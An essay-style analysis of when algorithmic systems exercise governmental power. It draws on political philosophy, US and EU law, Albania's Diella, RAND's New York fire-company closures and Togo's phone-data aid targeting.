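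Lazar does not count AI systems as intermediaries if they only supply analysis for human decisions made elsewhere, such as risk scores for judges or models that agencies use to decide where resources should go. But in his essay on democratic duties of explanation, he says that computational systems govern when agencies use them in their administrative functions. The sensible reading is that an agency can govern with a tool that doesn't itself stand between people, such as a damage map on an official's desk. A program that sends the day's route straight to each driver is closer to an intermediary, because the agencies, drivers and residents deal with one another through it.

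The boat company governs on this test. Its software must apply some rule, such as favouring the nearest roof, the most people per trip or the fastest-rising water, and the crews carry it out. A lone captain who picks a roof by instinct has power over the people she leaves behind but sets no norm for anyone. Lazar holds that a right to govern corresponds to a duty not to resist or interfere, which need not include a duty to obey, so the right can apply even to people who have nothing to obey. If the company had that right, a man who took one of its boats to fetch his mother from a low-ranked roof would be wronging somebody. Many people would doubt that he was, which is a reason to ask where the company's right could come from.

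Chess clubs and families also settle, implement and enforce norms, which makes the definition look far too broad. Lazar replies that the demands on those who govern vary with the stakes. Someone who acts within an area that is properly hers needs very little justification. If B loves A and A doesn't love B, A has power over B's happiness, but she owes him no hearing and no published rules. A club owes its members fair treatment under its own rules, and a body that rations food owes a great deal more. This reply doesn't fully resolve the difficulty, because people can disagree about how high the stakes are, but they can at least investigate that, for example by finding out how many people go hungry when the rationing formula changes.

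### Dependence

In *Between Samaritans and States* (2015), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein argues that large humanitarian organisations such as Oxfam, CARE and Doctors Without Borders are sometimes partly governmental, although they are officially non-governmental. They provide what governments usually provide and help to shape public policy. A charity that runs the only clinics in a district and helps the health ministry plan next year's spending does both. As the book's title indicates, Rubenstein places such organisations between the Good Samaritan and a state. The Samaritan helped one stranger he happened to meet, and nobody expects him to explain why he didn't help another, whereas a state has continuing duties to everyone on its territory. An organisation that feeds a region year after year partly resembles each of them.

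Lazar has a similar idea in *Automatic Authorities*, where he writes that private companies govern areas of life that states have left ungoverned. But Rubenstein's argument applies even if a charity does not want to make rules, because it starts from the position of the people who receive the service.

Suppose a charity works in two districts of 10,000 families each. In the east it feeds 9,000 families, who have no other source of food. In the west it feeds 500, all of whom could use a state depot instead. A change in its software cuts deliveries by a tenth in both places. As a result, 900 families in the east lose their food, while 50 in the west have to walk to the depot. The program and the change are identical, but the charity is doing far more of a government's work in the east.

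Weber's remark about tasks complicates the test, because if no task has always belonged to the state, "what governments usually provide" will differ from one country and century to the next. Some governments run railways and hospitals, and others run neither. Rubenstein's defenders can accept this, because what matters to a family is who provides food or medicine where they live and whom people there expect to step in when it runs out. The dependence part of the test then has to exclude ordinary businesses. A baker with a rival across the street doesn't count as governing, but the only baker in a besieged town begins to. That seems right, though it is odd to think of her as partly a government.

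The test also works well for the boat company. Governments usually organise flood rescue, and for one night 300 people have nobody else to rescue them. The company's role is strongly governmental until officials arrive with their own boats in the morning, and much less so afterwards.

### The standing of whoever acts

Suppose a court sentences a thief to a year in prison, but before the state can act, his neighbour locks him in a cellar for exactly a year. The neighbour has kidnapped him, even if the conditions match those of a prison. Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel build on this kind of intuition in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013) to argue that some acts, above all punishment and war, change their nature when private agents perform them. On their account, a public agent must take part in a practice that political officeholders can direct and redirect as it goes on, and must defer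 to their view of the public interest. A uniform or a state salary isn't enough. A contractor, they argue, acts on its own judgement of what its contract requires.

Chiara Cordelli extends the argument to welfare and public administration in *The Privatized State* (2020). No statute settles every case in advance, so somebody has to decide which families count as homeless or which needs are urgent. Cordelli argues that when private organisations make such decisions on a large scale, they subject some people to the private will of others, even if they mean well and choose sensibly. She draws on Kant, for whom escaping that condition is the reason to have a state.

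Lifeboats are an awkward case for this view. A charity, the Royal National Lifeboat Institution, runs most of Britain's lifeboats, and a rescue at sea is still a rescue when volunteers carry it out. Dorfman and Harel can reply that they never claimed every useful service has to be public. Cordelli's argument allows a finer distinction. Steering a lifeboat leaves little room to decide who matters more, but choosing which of two sinking yachts gets the only boat leaves much more. Britain divides the work in roughly this way, with a government agency, HM Coastguard, coordinating the response.

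A more troublesome objection to the privatisation argument is that civil servants use discretion too, and a strict contract can leave a contractor with less of it than an official has. Cordelli and her allies have to reply that an official's discretion differs because she exercises it inside a public body that can correct her. If a ministry can read and change every weight in a program, the program follows its directions more exactly than any official would, so using it seems compatible with both accounts. The difficulty is with choices that the ministry didn't know it was leaving to someone else. In Greece, the volunteers who wrote Eva's correction for slow laboratories changed which travellers got tests, and Cordelli's argument applies much more strongly to them than to the software.

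Dorfman and Harel's argument gives little reason to call the boat company's rescues governmental, because rescue isn't an act like punishment. On Cordelli's account, though, whoever ranks the roofs should do so in the name of everyone in the valley. The company may be excused for ranking them when no official can get there, but it isn't entitled to keep doing so.

### Markets, forecasts and the Red Cross

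A test that counts everything influential as government is useless, because markets, weather forecasts and the Red Cross all shape people's lives. In a competitive market nobody decides the price of bread, so nobody makes a binding allocation or sets the norm. But a company that runs a marketplace can write the rules for sellers and exclude those who break them. Lazar's test covers the company but not trade in general.

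Forecasts are harder to classify, because a forecast can give power over people without telling them what to do. Four of the tests exclude forecasting. Under Rubenstein's it counts to some extent, since governments usually provide forecasts and fishing crews depend on them. A critic could say this test includes too much, but a weak "yes" may be right, because a state that quietly stopped warning one stretch of coast would owe the people there an explanation.

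Whether the Red Cross governs depends on what a particular branch does and where. A branch that hands out blankets alongside a functioning state service is helping much as a neighbour would. But if it runs the only water supply in a town the state has abandoned, and decides which streets get water on which days, it is governing by the tests of allocation, norms and dependence.

### Applying the tests to three systems

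The flood forecaster in the table belongs to a state weather office and publishes the chance that each street will flood. The aid allocator belongs to a charity and determines each day which districts get its food. Residents of the region have no other source of food. The research-funding ranker scores 200 proposals for a public council, which funds the top 40. A company supplied the ranker and chose its criteria.

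| Test | Flood forecaster | Aid allocator | Research-funding ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force (Weber, Nozick) | No | No: the drivers are unarmed and nobody has to take the food | No, although the state can compel people to pay the taxes behind the grants |
| Allocation (Easton) | No: readers make their own decisions | Yes, if drivers and residents treat the plan as binding | Yes, for public research money |
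| Norms (Lazar) | No | Yes: the formula settles which districts count as neediest | Yes: the criteria settle what counts as fundable research |
| Dependence (Rubenstein) | Partly: governments usually issue flood warnings, and residents rely on them | Yes, strongly | Partly: governments usually fund research, but some applicants have other funders |
| Standing (Dorfman and Harel; Cordelli) | No: the forecast is the same whoever makes it | Dorfman and Harel: probably not. Cordelli: yes, because a private body decides whose need comes first | Dorfman and Harel: probably not. Cordelli: yes, because a company's criteria decide who gets public money |

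These verdicts depend on how people use a system. Suppose the emergency office orders the evacuation of every street whose chance of flooding is above a threshold, and the police enforce the order. If 2,000 households live on streets above 50 per cent and 1,200 on streets above 60, officials who raise the threshold from 50 to 60 release 800 households from the order. The forecaster is the same program as before, but its estimates now help determine which households are subject to a binding norm backed by force. The officials who set the threshold are governing. The developer may share in their power without realising it, because if she recalibrates the model so that every estimate rises by ten points, the same 800 households fall under the order again.

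Much of the disagreement in the table comes from the tests' different purposes. Weber wanted to distinguish the state from other associations, and Easton wanted to define the subject matter of political science. Neither asked who owes a justification to whom, so a "no" on either test doesn't excuse anyone from giving one. Lazar and Rubenstein ask when power has to meet standards like those we set for governments, so their tests cover private bodies that threaten no one. Dorfman, Harel and Cordelli ask which tasks a state may hand over. Someone can therefore accept Weber's definition of the state and still hold the aid charity to Lazar's proposed standards.

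For the same reason, anyone judging a coordinating system should choose the test that fits the decision at hand rather than count the yeses in a column. For a court, that will usually be one of the law's own tests. If the question is whether the system's operator needs power to compel people, the relevant test is force. If a ministry wants to hand the work to a contractor, Cordelli's argument is most relevant. When residents ask for published rules and a way to appeal, norms and dependence matter most, and the two tests work better together. The chess club sets norms, but its members can leave, and the fishing crews depend on a forecast that contains no orders. The aid charity sets the rule and feeds people who have nowhere else to go, so it owes them an explanation of its formula even though it has never threatened anyone.

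## Which functions the law reserves to government

Courts must apply the tests set by statutes and earlier cases, not whichever philosophical test seems most fitting. In the United States, separate bodies of law cover which work federal agencies may contract out, when the Constitution binds a private organisation, and how much power the government may give such an organisation. Software that raises no problem under one of these can raise a serious problem under another.

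### Work that only federal employees may do

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, or FAIR Act, defines an "inherently governmental function" as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. This definition is nearly circular, because it reserves for federal employees the work that only they should do. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) adds two tests, and a function that meets either one is inherently governmental. Under the nature test, work that exercises sovereign power, such as arresting someone or representing the country in an intergovernmental body, qualifies however little judgement it involves.

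Under the discretion test, a function is inherently governmental if whoever performs it commits the government to one course of action where others were possible. There is an exception when existing rules set a range of acceptable decisions and officials meaningfully oversee the choices made within it. Suppose a relief agency hires a company to distribute water after a hurricane. If the contract only requires the company to help the neediest districts, the company decides what counts as need and commits the government to that decision. If officials name the districts, set a minimum and maximum number of trucks for each and review the results, the company may use its discretion within those limits.

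The letter also lists examples, including setting the priorities of federal programmes and selecting grant recipients. The office added grants after a public consultation, reasoning that choosing a recipient binds the government. It rejected another suggestion, a "principal-agent" test that would have reserved any function where outsiders are hard to control and the risks are serious. The office expected this test to cover much the same functions as the other two and to cause confusion. That may have been right for human contractors in 2011. But people worry about opaque software because it is hard to control, and the two tests the office kept address that problem less directly.

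### Advice that settles the outcome

Giving officials information or recommendations is not normally an inherently governmental function, so a company that only ranks grant proposals does not seem to be performing one. But the office makes an exception for work so extensive, or so close to the agency's final product, that it effectively pre-empts the officials' decision. The officials' approval can't be a "rubber stamp", which the office describes as complete dependence on the contractor's superior knowledge, with no ability to evaluate a draft independently or consider alternatives. Agencies must also consider whether a shortage of time would undermine their control.

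Suppose officials use the research-funding ranker and read only the top 50 of the 200 proposals before choosing 40. They have used real judgement on those 50, but the ranking has eliminated the other 150 without any official reading them. On a natural reading of the exception, the company that supplies the ranker has taken over part of the selection, even though its contract describes the ranking as advice.

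The rule has a gap, however, because it distinguishes employees from contractors, and software is neither. A model that a company supplies is a contractor's work product. If federal employees build the same model, there is no contractor to exclude, although their colleagues may understand it no better than if a company had supplied it. The office's stated aim is that government action should result from officials' informed and independent judgement. That aim would count against relying on a model officials do not understand, but the ban on contracting out would not cover a model built by employees.

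The ban is still in force. *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the government's purchasing rules), keeps it in Part 7 and requires agencies to determine in writing, before seeking bids, that none of the work is inherently governmental. This determination should emphasise how far a contractor's services or work products restrict officials' discretion, so the rules still address the concern about decisive advice. The new list of examples does not include the selection of grant recipients, and the text doesn't mention the 2011 letter, so the letter's standing is less clear. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7* has required military contracting officers to use the new Part 7 since 1 February 2026. The government proposed permanent rules that June, as the law firm Wiley explains in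 *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, and took comments until 23 July.

This gives a rejected applicant little to use in court. The letter creates no enforceable rights and is not presented as an interpretation of the Constitution or any statute. Even if a court found a function inherently governmental under a constitutional test, the executive branch might still be able to contract it out, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014).

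### When the Constitution binds a private body

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments. Someone who wants to invoke it against a company usually has to show "state action", meaning that the company's conduct counts as the state's.

In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a shipbuilding company owned the whole town of Chickasaw, including its streets. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature on a sidewalk there and refused to leave, and the state convicted her of trespassing. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the town worked like any other and the people in it needed free speech and religious freedom as much as anyone else. The company's ownership of the land was not enough to justify restricting those freedoms.

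*Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974) largely prevents *Marsh* from being extended to private bodies just because many people depend on them. A private utility in Pennsylvania cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity over unpaid bills, and she argued that she was entitled to notice and a hearing first. The Court held that the cut-off was not state action, although the state heavily regulated the company and it may have had a monopoly. Supplying an essential service wasn't enough, because the power had to be one "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State", and very few are. In a 2019 case about a public-access television channel, the Court gave running elections and operating a company town as examples.

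The company with the twelve boats in the flooded valley would probably fall outside this doctrine. Volunteers have always rescued people from floods, so rescue has never belonged exclusively to the state. It wouldn't matter that the 300 people on the roofs have no one else to rescue them. The outcome could change if the sheriff adopted the company's list and ordered other boats away, because courts also find state action when officials take part in a private body's actions.

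Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Jackson*, noted that the majority's reasoning would seemingly also cover a utility that refused to serve Black customers. Defenders of the narrow test can answer that legislatures can pass anti-discrimination and consumer laws, and that applying the Constitution to every important business would leave little private choice. These are good reasons for courts to be cautious, but not for thinking that Jackson or the people on the roofs are owed nothing.

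### Handing power to a private body

A different doctrine limits the government's ability to give regulatory power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected especially to giving this power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would regulate. Congress then let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices to an agency, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the agency.

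The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied these precedents to a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into it according to a quarterly "contribution factor":

$$\text{contribution factor} = \frac{\text{the fund's projected expenses}}{\text{the companies' total projected revenue}}$$

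The factor for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2 per cent, so a company that expected $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million. A private non-profit corporation prepares the projections. This work looks like accounting, and small errors in it can take money from people who never dealt with the corporation. If it had overestimated expenses by 5 per cent and nobody had noticed, the factor would have been 26.46 per cent, and the company would have paid $126,000 too much.

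The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appoints the corporation's board and approves its budget. The corporation may not make policy and must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear. The corporation publishes its projections before the quarter begins, and the FCC can revise them before setting the factor. The challengers pointed to a regulation under which the factor is "deemed approved" after 14 days, but by then the FCC has already reviewed the projections and published the factor. The 14 days only give it another chance to revise the factor. A dispatch plan that goes out after ten minutes unless an officer stops it has had no such earlier review, so the case supports it less than the similar wording suggests.

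The challengers also argued that the FCC almost always accepts the corporation's figures. The Court answered that how often the FCC approves them doesn't matter, as long as they can't take effect without its approval. The FCC might rarely revise the figures because it isn't paying attention, because the two bodies settle problems informally beforehand, or because the rules leave the corporation little to decide. The Court didn't need to know which explanation was right, because it was asking who has the legal power to decide, and officials keep that power even when they are inattentive. A low override rate for software is ambiguous in the same way.

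### What control of a model would require

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that US agencies could use machine learning even to make rules and decide individual cases without giving away power unconstitutionally. A machine-learning system needs a mathematically precise objective, so officials have to state their goals more exactly than many statutes do. The system also has no business interests, unlike the coal producers in *Carter Coal*. Coglianese and Lehr compare algorithms to measuring instruments such as thermometers, which agencies have long relied on without anyone considering this a transfer of governmental power.

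The argument works well against the claim that using a model is automatically an unlawful delegation. It is less convincing about control, because a precise objective can leave important choices open, such as how to correct for slow laboratories in Greece's border testing. A model's supplier can also have interests, even if the model has none. For instance, a company that sells computing time may profit if its model favours research that uses a lot of it.

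*Consumers' Research* seems to require only that officials can refuse or change what the model recommends. The procurement office's standard also requires that they be able to evaluate the work themselves. Whether an agency can meet that standard with a fast system depends largely on staffing. Suppose a program proposes 600 truck assignments a day and an official needs four minutes to evaluate one. Evaluating them all would take 40 hours, or a day's work for five people. An agency with two such officials could evaluate only 240 and would have to approve the other 360 without evaluating them if it wanted to use them all that day.

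Officials can keep control without reviewing every assignment. They could decide in advance that no district's deliveries may fall by more than a tenth in a day, and review only the assignments that would exceed that limit. They would also need enough expertise to recognise when the limit is wrong, the right to change the program's settings, and some way to keep trucks moving if they switch it off. An agency that lacks these may still satisfy the Constitution, but it has given the program more control than its formal approval implies.

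### Whether an automated output is a decision

Control matters less to the person affected if the law doesn't recognise an output as a decision. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest, explaining that an official had entered details into a program that produced the letter from a template. No one had decided to cancel the rest of the interest.

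In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that this case involved only the expression. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, partly because automated systems are undermining the expectation that every official decision involves human thought. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

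The majority's test reasonably prevents a typing error from cancelling a large debt, but it puts the risk of the agency's mistakes on the people who rely on its letters. Under the test, the less thought officials give to an output, the weaker the claim that there is a decision to challenge. That would be a problem for people affected by a fully automated system, which the case didn't involve, though they might still be able to challenge the agency's later attempt to enforce the result.

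Australia's parliament has dealt with this problem in particular statutes. Under the Migration Act, the minister may arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions, which the law treats as the minister's own. This gives the affected person someone to challenge, even though the minister didn't consider the case. Pressure for general rules grew after Robodebt, a welfare-debt scheme that *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. The government began consulting on a general framework in late 2024. A separate amendment to the Privacy Act, due to take effect in December 2026, requires organisations' privacy policies to disclose certain uses of computer programs in decisions about people, but it doesn't change what counts as a decision.

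Blycha and colleagues see a similar gap in systems of several AI agents. Technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a database, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They propose a register that ties each system to an identified legal person. The register would make the responsible party easier to find, but it couldn't give that party legal authority it lacked.

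### Emergency dispatch under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates many systems according to their use, whoever runs them. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, prioritizing those dispatches, and triaging emergency patients. A private ambulance company can therefore have the same basic duties as a city fire service. The Act makes exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task.

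Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation, and design the systems so that people can oversee and override them. The Act specifically mentions automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

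These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act also lets civil-protection authorities start using a high-risk system without the usual prior checks if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life. They must seek authorisation during or after its use and stop immediately if the regulator refuses. Even with this exception, the Act has an advantage over the American state-action test, because someone waiting for an ambulance doesn't have to prove that providing ambulances is traditionally a government function. But the Act doesn't determine who should have the power to dispatch ambulances, and a company could fulfil every duty without having any right to run a city's emergency service.

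### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented a program called Diella as a member of his cabinet. It had started that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama said it would gradually take over awarding public contracts and make them free of corruption.

Albania gave a program, Diella, the title of minister, but the president's decree made Rama, who already held office, legally responsible for creating and operating it. Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be eligible to sit in parliament, which a program is not.

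Diella could still have power in practice. If officials signed every contract it recommended, the people who set its criteria, including staff at AKSHI, the state agency that developed it, would largely decide who got public money. In December 2025 AKSHI's director and her deputy were under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations concerned people, not the program, but they show why a losing bidder should ask who controls Diella's criteria and who signs the contract, since doing both would give an official more power than the title of minister alone.

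### What a legal classification can show

Applying the law to the three systems from the comparison of philosophical tests gives quite different results. The table is based on the assumptions that the weather office and the research council are US federal bodies and that the EU's rules would apply to the same systems in Europe.

| Legal question | Flood forecaster, run by a weather office | Aid allocator, run by a charity | Research-funding ranker, supplied by a company to a public council |
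|---|---|---|---|
| Is the work inherently governmental? | Probably not: it provides information | The rule doesn't apply without a federal contract | Selecting recipients is, on the 2011 list. Ranking is not, unless it pre-empts the council |
| Does the Constitution bind the operator? | Yes, because the office is part of the government | Probably not, even if people have no other food | It binds the council, but probably not the company |
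| Is there an unlawful private delegation? | No | No, because no law gave the charity its role | Probably not, if the council keeps the final say |
| Is it high-risk under the EU AI Act? | Probably not, unless it is meant to set dispatch priorities | Probably not, if the charity acts independently of the state | No: the list doesn't include research funding |

These laws barely apply to the aid allocator, even though the tests of norms and dependence gave the strongest case for counting it as governing. Where elected legislatures have considered which functions to reserve to government, their judgement deserves respect. But if a legislature never considered a charity's allocation software, its silence isn't approval.

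Legal classification is most useful for finding out whom to challenge, what procedure that person had to follow and what a court can order. It is weaker evidence of what anyone deserves, because it can change while the power stays the same. For example, choosing who gets a research grant mattered just as much before the procurement office listed it in 2011, and the legal change on 2 December 2027 will not make an ambulance dispatcher's software more dangerous.

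## AI in emergency response: rationing, dispatch and aid

Emergency services used computer models to place their crews decades before they had machine learning. In 1968 New York City and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, set up an institute to analyse the city's services, and one of its first contracts was with the fire department. According to *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004), the department needed help because fire alarms had risen from 116,000 a year in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968. Some fire companies (crews with an engine or ladder truck) were answering more than 8,000 a year, nearly one an hour. Kolesar was on the RAND team, so this is a participant's account.

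### The square-root law

The team's most useful result was also one of its simplest. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, related the distance a fire company travels to the number of companies in a district, and confirmed the relation with simulations and measurements:

$$E[D] = k\sqrt{\frac{A}{n-b}}$$

Here $E[D]$ is the expected distance to a fire, $A$ is the district's area, $n$ is the number of companies stationed there, $b$ is the average number that are busy, and $k$ is a constant. Each available company covers an area of $A/(n-b)$ on average, and distances within an area grow with the square root of its size. Halving the expected distance therefore takes four times as many available companies.

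*A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* describes how the number of busy engines depends on how often alarms come in and how much work each one takes. Suppose a district has 16 engines and gets four alarms an hour. If each alarm occupies two engines for half an hour, four engines are busy on average and 12 are free. If the department sends three engines to each alarm, six are busy, ten are free, and the expected travel distance is about 10 per cent longer. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their 1998 book, Wallace and Wallace (2017) complain that RAND assumed two engines per alarm in New York, although the fire department's standard was three until late 1974. They also complain that the city presented the models as too complicated for citizens to understand, although the most difficult mathematics in them was a square root.

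### How New York chose which companies to close

RAND's allocation model divided the city into areas and put each area in one of seven hazard classes, such as high-rise offices or dense housing with a high fire risk. It then compared response times within each class. According to Wallace and Wallace, an area with shorter response times than its class average lost one or more fire companies. From 1975, a second model helped pick the company by finding the one whose removal would lengthen average travel times least.

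The city closed six companies and permanently moved seven in 1972. It closed more during a severe budget crisis, and by 1978, by Green and Kolesar's count, it had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued and lost, partly because the city could cite a strong analysis.

Other counts differ. Thomson (2012), in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, cites 35 fire companies cut between 1972 and 1975. Wolfe, in *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, counts 28 disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977, although her borough figures add up to only 21 openings. The totals depend largely on the starting year and on whether a company that moved a few blocks counts as a closure. Counting from 1965 includes companies the city added in the late 1960s, when the firefighters' unions forced it to reinforce the busiest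 neighbourhoods. On that count, the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five.

People disagree much more sharply about the closures' effects. Wallace and Wallace argue that the closures fell mostly on poor, crowded, minority neighbourhoods and triggered an epidemic of building fires. The journalist Flood, in *The Fires*, also blames the RAND models, and his publisher says the fires displaced more than 600,000 people. Wolfe, who knew the fire chief John O'Hagan and wrote to defend him against Flood, answers that RAND supplied measuring tools and was not present when O'Hagan and his staff made the decisions. She blames the fires on accidents, arson and the social upheaval of the time. She also points out that 310 people died in fires in 1970, when the department was at its largest, and 245 in 1975, when it had nearly 3,000 fewer firefighters.

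The fall in deaths is evidence against the claim that the cuts made fires deadlier across the city. It is weaker evidence about housing, Wallace and Wallace's main subject, because a fire can destroy a building after everyone has got out. Timing is a problem for their argument, because alarms had nearly doubled before the first closure. The closures therefore can't have started the rise, though they may well have made it worse. Citywide totals can't show how much worse; that would require comparing neighbourhoods that lost a fire company with similar ones that kept theirs.

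The criticism of RAND's objective is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what caused the fires. The team wanted to reduce deaths and damage but measured response times. In a 1975 passage that Thomson quotes, it acknowledged that it was presuming a link between the two without knowing its size. According to Wallace and Wallace, team member Edward Ignall had asked colleagues in 1972 or 1973 what a minute of response time was worth. RAND published initial findings on how damage varied with distance, *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), only after the city had closed most of the companies. Wallace and Wallace questioned the team's professional competence in *Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), published in the journal *Management Science*. Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980) that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations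 and using an unrelated paper as the occasion.

### Three ways to share twenty fire companies

An invented example shows how much depends on the objective. Harbour and Hill are districts of equal area in the same hazard class. Harbour has 16 available fire companies and Hill has 4, but Harbour has ten times as many fires. If the expected distance to a fire is half a mile in Harbour, it is one mile in Hill under the square-root law.

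If the city moves two companies from Harbour to Hill, Hill's expected distance falls by 18 per cent and Harbour's rises by 7 per cent. The average distance per fire still rises by about 3 per cent, because ten of every eleven fires are in Harbour.

An official who thinks every neighbourhood should get equally prompt service will approve of the move and continue until each district has ten companies. One who wants the shortest average distance per fire will leave the companies where they are, since 16 and 4 is already the best split for that. One who wants to limit damage may move companies the other way. If fires spread so fast through Harbour's tenements that each extra yard of distance adds three times as much damage there as in Hill, the city would do best to move two companies out of Hill.

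| Objective | Companies in Harbour | Companies in Hill | Distance in Harbour (miles) | Distance in Hill (miles) | Average per fire (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distances | 10 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Shortest average distance | 16 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Least damage | 18 | 2 | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.56 |

The square-root law holds in all three rows. Officials can use it to predict the waits under each split, but not to decide whether a household in Hill should wait three times as long as one in Harbour because its neighbours have fewer fires. That is a political choice, and whoever writes the model's objective makes it, even if they don't think of it as political.

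Kenneth Rider, another member of the RAND team, built a version that left part of this choice to the fire chief, who could adjust one parameter to favour either a short average travel time across the city or similar times in every region, and then look at the resulting allocations. Jersey City and Tacoma used it. This design is more transparent than a model with a fixed objective, but the parameter only covers the range between the first two rows of the table. No setting sends companies from Hill to Harbour, so Rider had already ruled out the allocation that someone most concerned about damage would choose.

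New York faced the same choice decades later. Thomson mapped more than 21,000 serious fires in the city from 2002 to 2010 against the six fire companies it closed in 2003 and the 20 it proposed to close in 2011. Of these 26 companies, 21 were in or right next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. She attributes this to the budget cycle. In good years the city adds companies where the fires are, which shortens response times there, and in bad years those short times make the same areas look overserved. She would first protect companies where incidents are concentrated, and then those where response times are long. This priority is reasonable, but it is one of several the city could choose, and families in quieter districts would wait longer under it.

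### Cash aid in Togo

The government of Togo had to ration cash aid in April 2020, when COVID-19 restrictions stopped many people from working. It launched Novissi, a programme that paid people about $10 every two weeks through their mobile phones. Togo had no register of household incomes and no time to build one, so the programme began with people around the capital, Lomé, whose voter registration listed an informal occupation. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method the government and researchers used to extend the programme to poorer rural areas.

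The researchers first used wealth estimates, which other models had derived from satellite images for each square of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres, to find the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. They then surveyed a sample of phone subscribers about their living standards, matched the answers to their phone records, and trained a model to predict poverty from phone use alone. The model could score every subscriber, including those outside the survey. The money was enough for the poorest 29 per cent in the eligible cantons.

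Aiken and colleagues tested the method on a survey of 8,915 subscribers. They compared it with other ways of choosing recipients that the government could have used at the time, by asking what share of the poorest 29 per cent each would have missed:

| Way of choosing recipients | Share of the poorest missed |
|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% |
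| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% |
| Random choice | 70% |
| The original rule for informal workers | 78% |

Of every 1,000 people the programme meant to help, the model would reach 470, the best of the simpler rules 410, and a lottery 300. That is a real gain for people who needed food, but the model would still miss more than half of them. Because the test assumes exactly as many payments as there are people in the target group, for each poor person the model misses, someone less poor gets a payment.

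The table leaves out people without a phone. They couldn't receive the money, and the researchers surveyed only phone subscribers, so the 53 per cent doesn't include them. If one in five of the poorest people had no phone, the true figure would be about 62 per cent. The simpler rules would also do worse, since Novissi paid everyone by phone. A better model couldn't have helped people without phones, who needed another way to be paid. The figures also depend on a survey index that captures only about half of the variation in what people consume, so the test may have counted some people as poor who weren't and missed others who were.

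Several parties shared the power over recipients. The government set the two objectives, poorest regions first and then poorest subscribers within them. Two phone operators supplied the records, the researchers chose how to measure poverty, and the budget determined the cutoff. A woman just above the cutoff would have had trouble finding out why she was excluded, because her score was a complicated function of her calls, texts and other phone use. A rule that puts the poorest occupations first is much easier to explain and contest, but according to the table it would have missed 60 more people in every 1,000. The researchers could not have learned from the data whether a reason people can understand is worth missing those people. In a crisis, when people are going hungry, I expect most recipients would say it isn't.

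The case for using phone records to target aid may weaken once the crisis eases. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months out of date, precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which wiped out most of the advantage over choosing by region. In a simulated national programme, a well-calibrated index based on a full household register missed 37 per cent of the poorest, against 50 per cent for phone records. Lack of time and of a register justified the phone method in 2020, but a government that kept using it for years could hardly keep giving those reasons.

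### What people still decide in 2026

Computers have been recommending emergency deployments since the 1970s. By 1975 New York had a RAND program that proposed moving fire companies to cover for busy ones, many times a day when alarms peaked. The city also had rules that fixed the response before anyone judged the case. Wallace and Wallace describe street alarm boxes through which callers were supposed to speak to a dispatcher. If nobody spoke, the dispatcher sent one engine, and later, at peak times, none. Some callers walked away before the dispatcher came on, and others couldn't hear over the traffic or struggled because English wasn't their first language. The rule kept engines available for known fires, but people who didn't know how the box worked could get less help or none.

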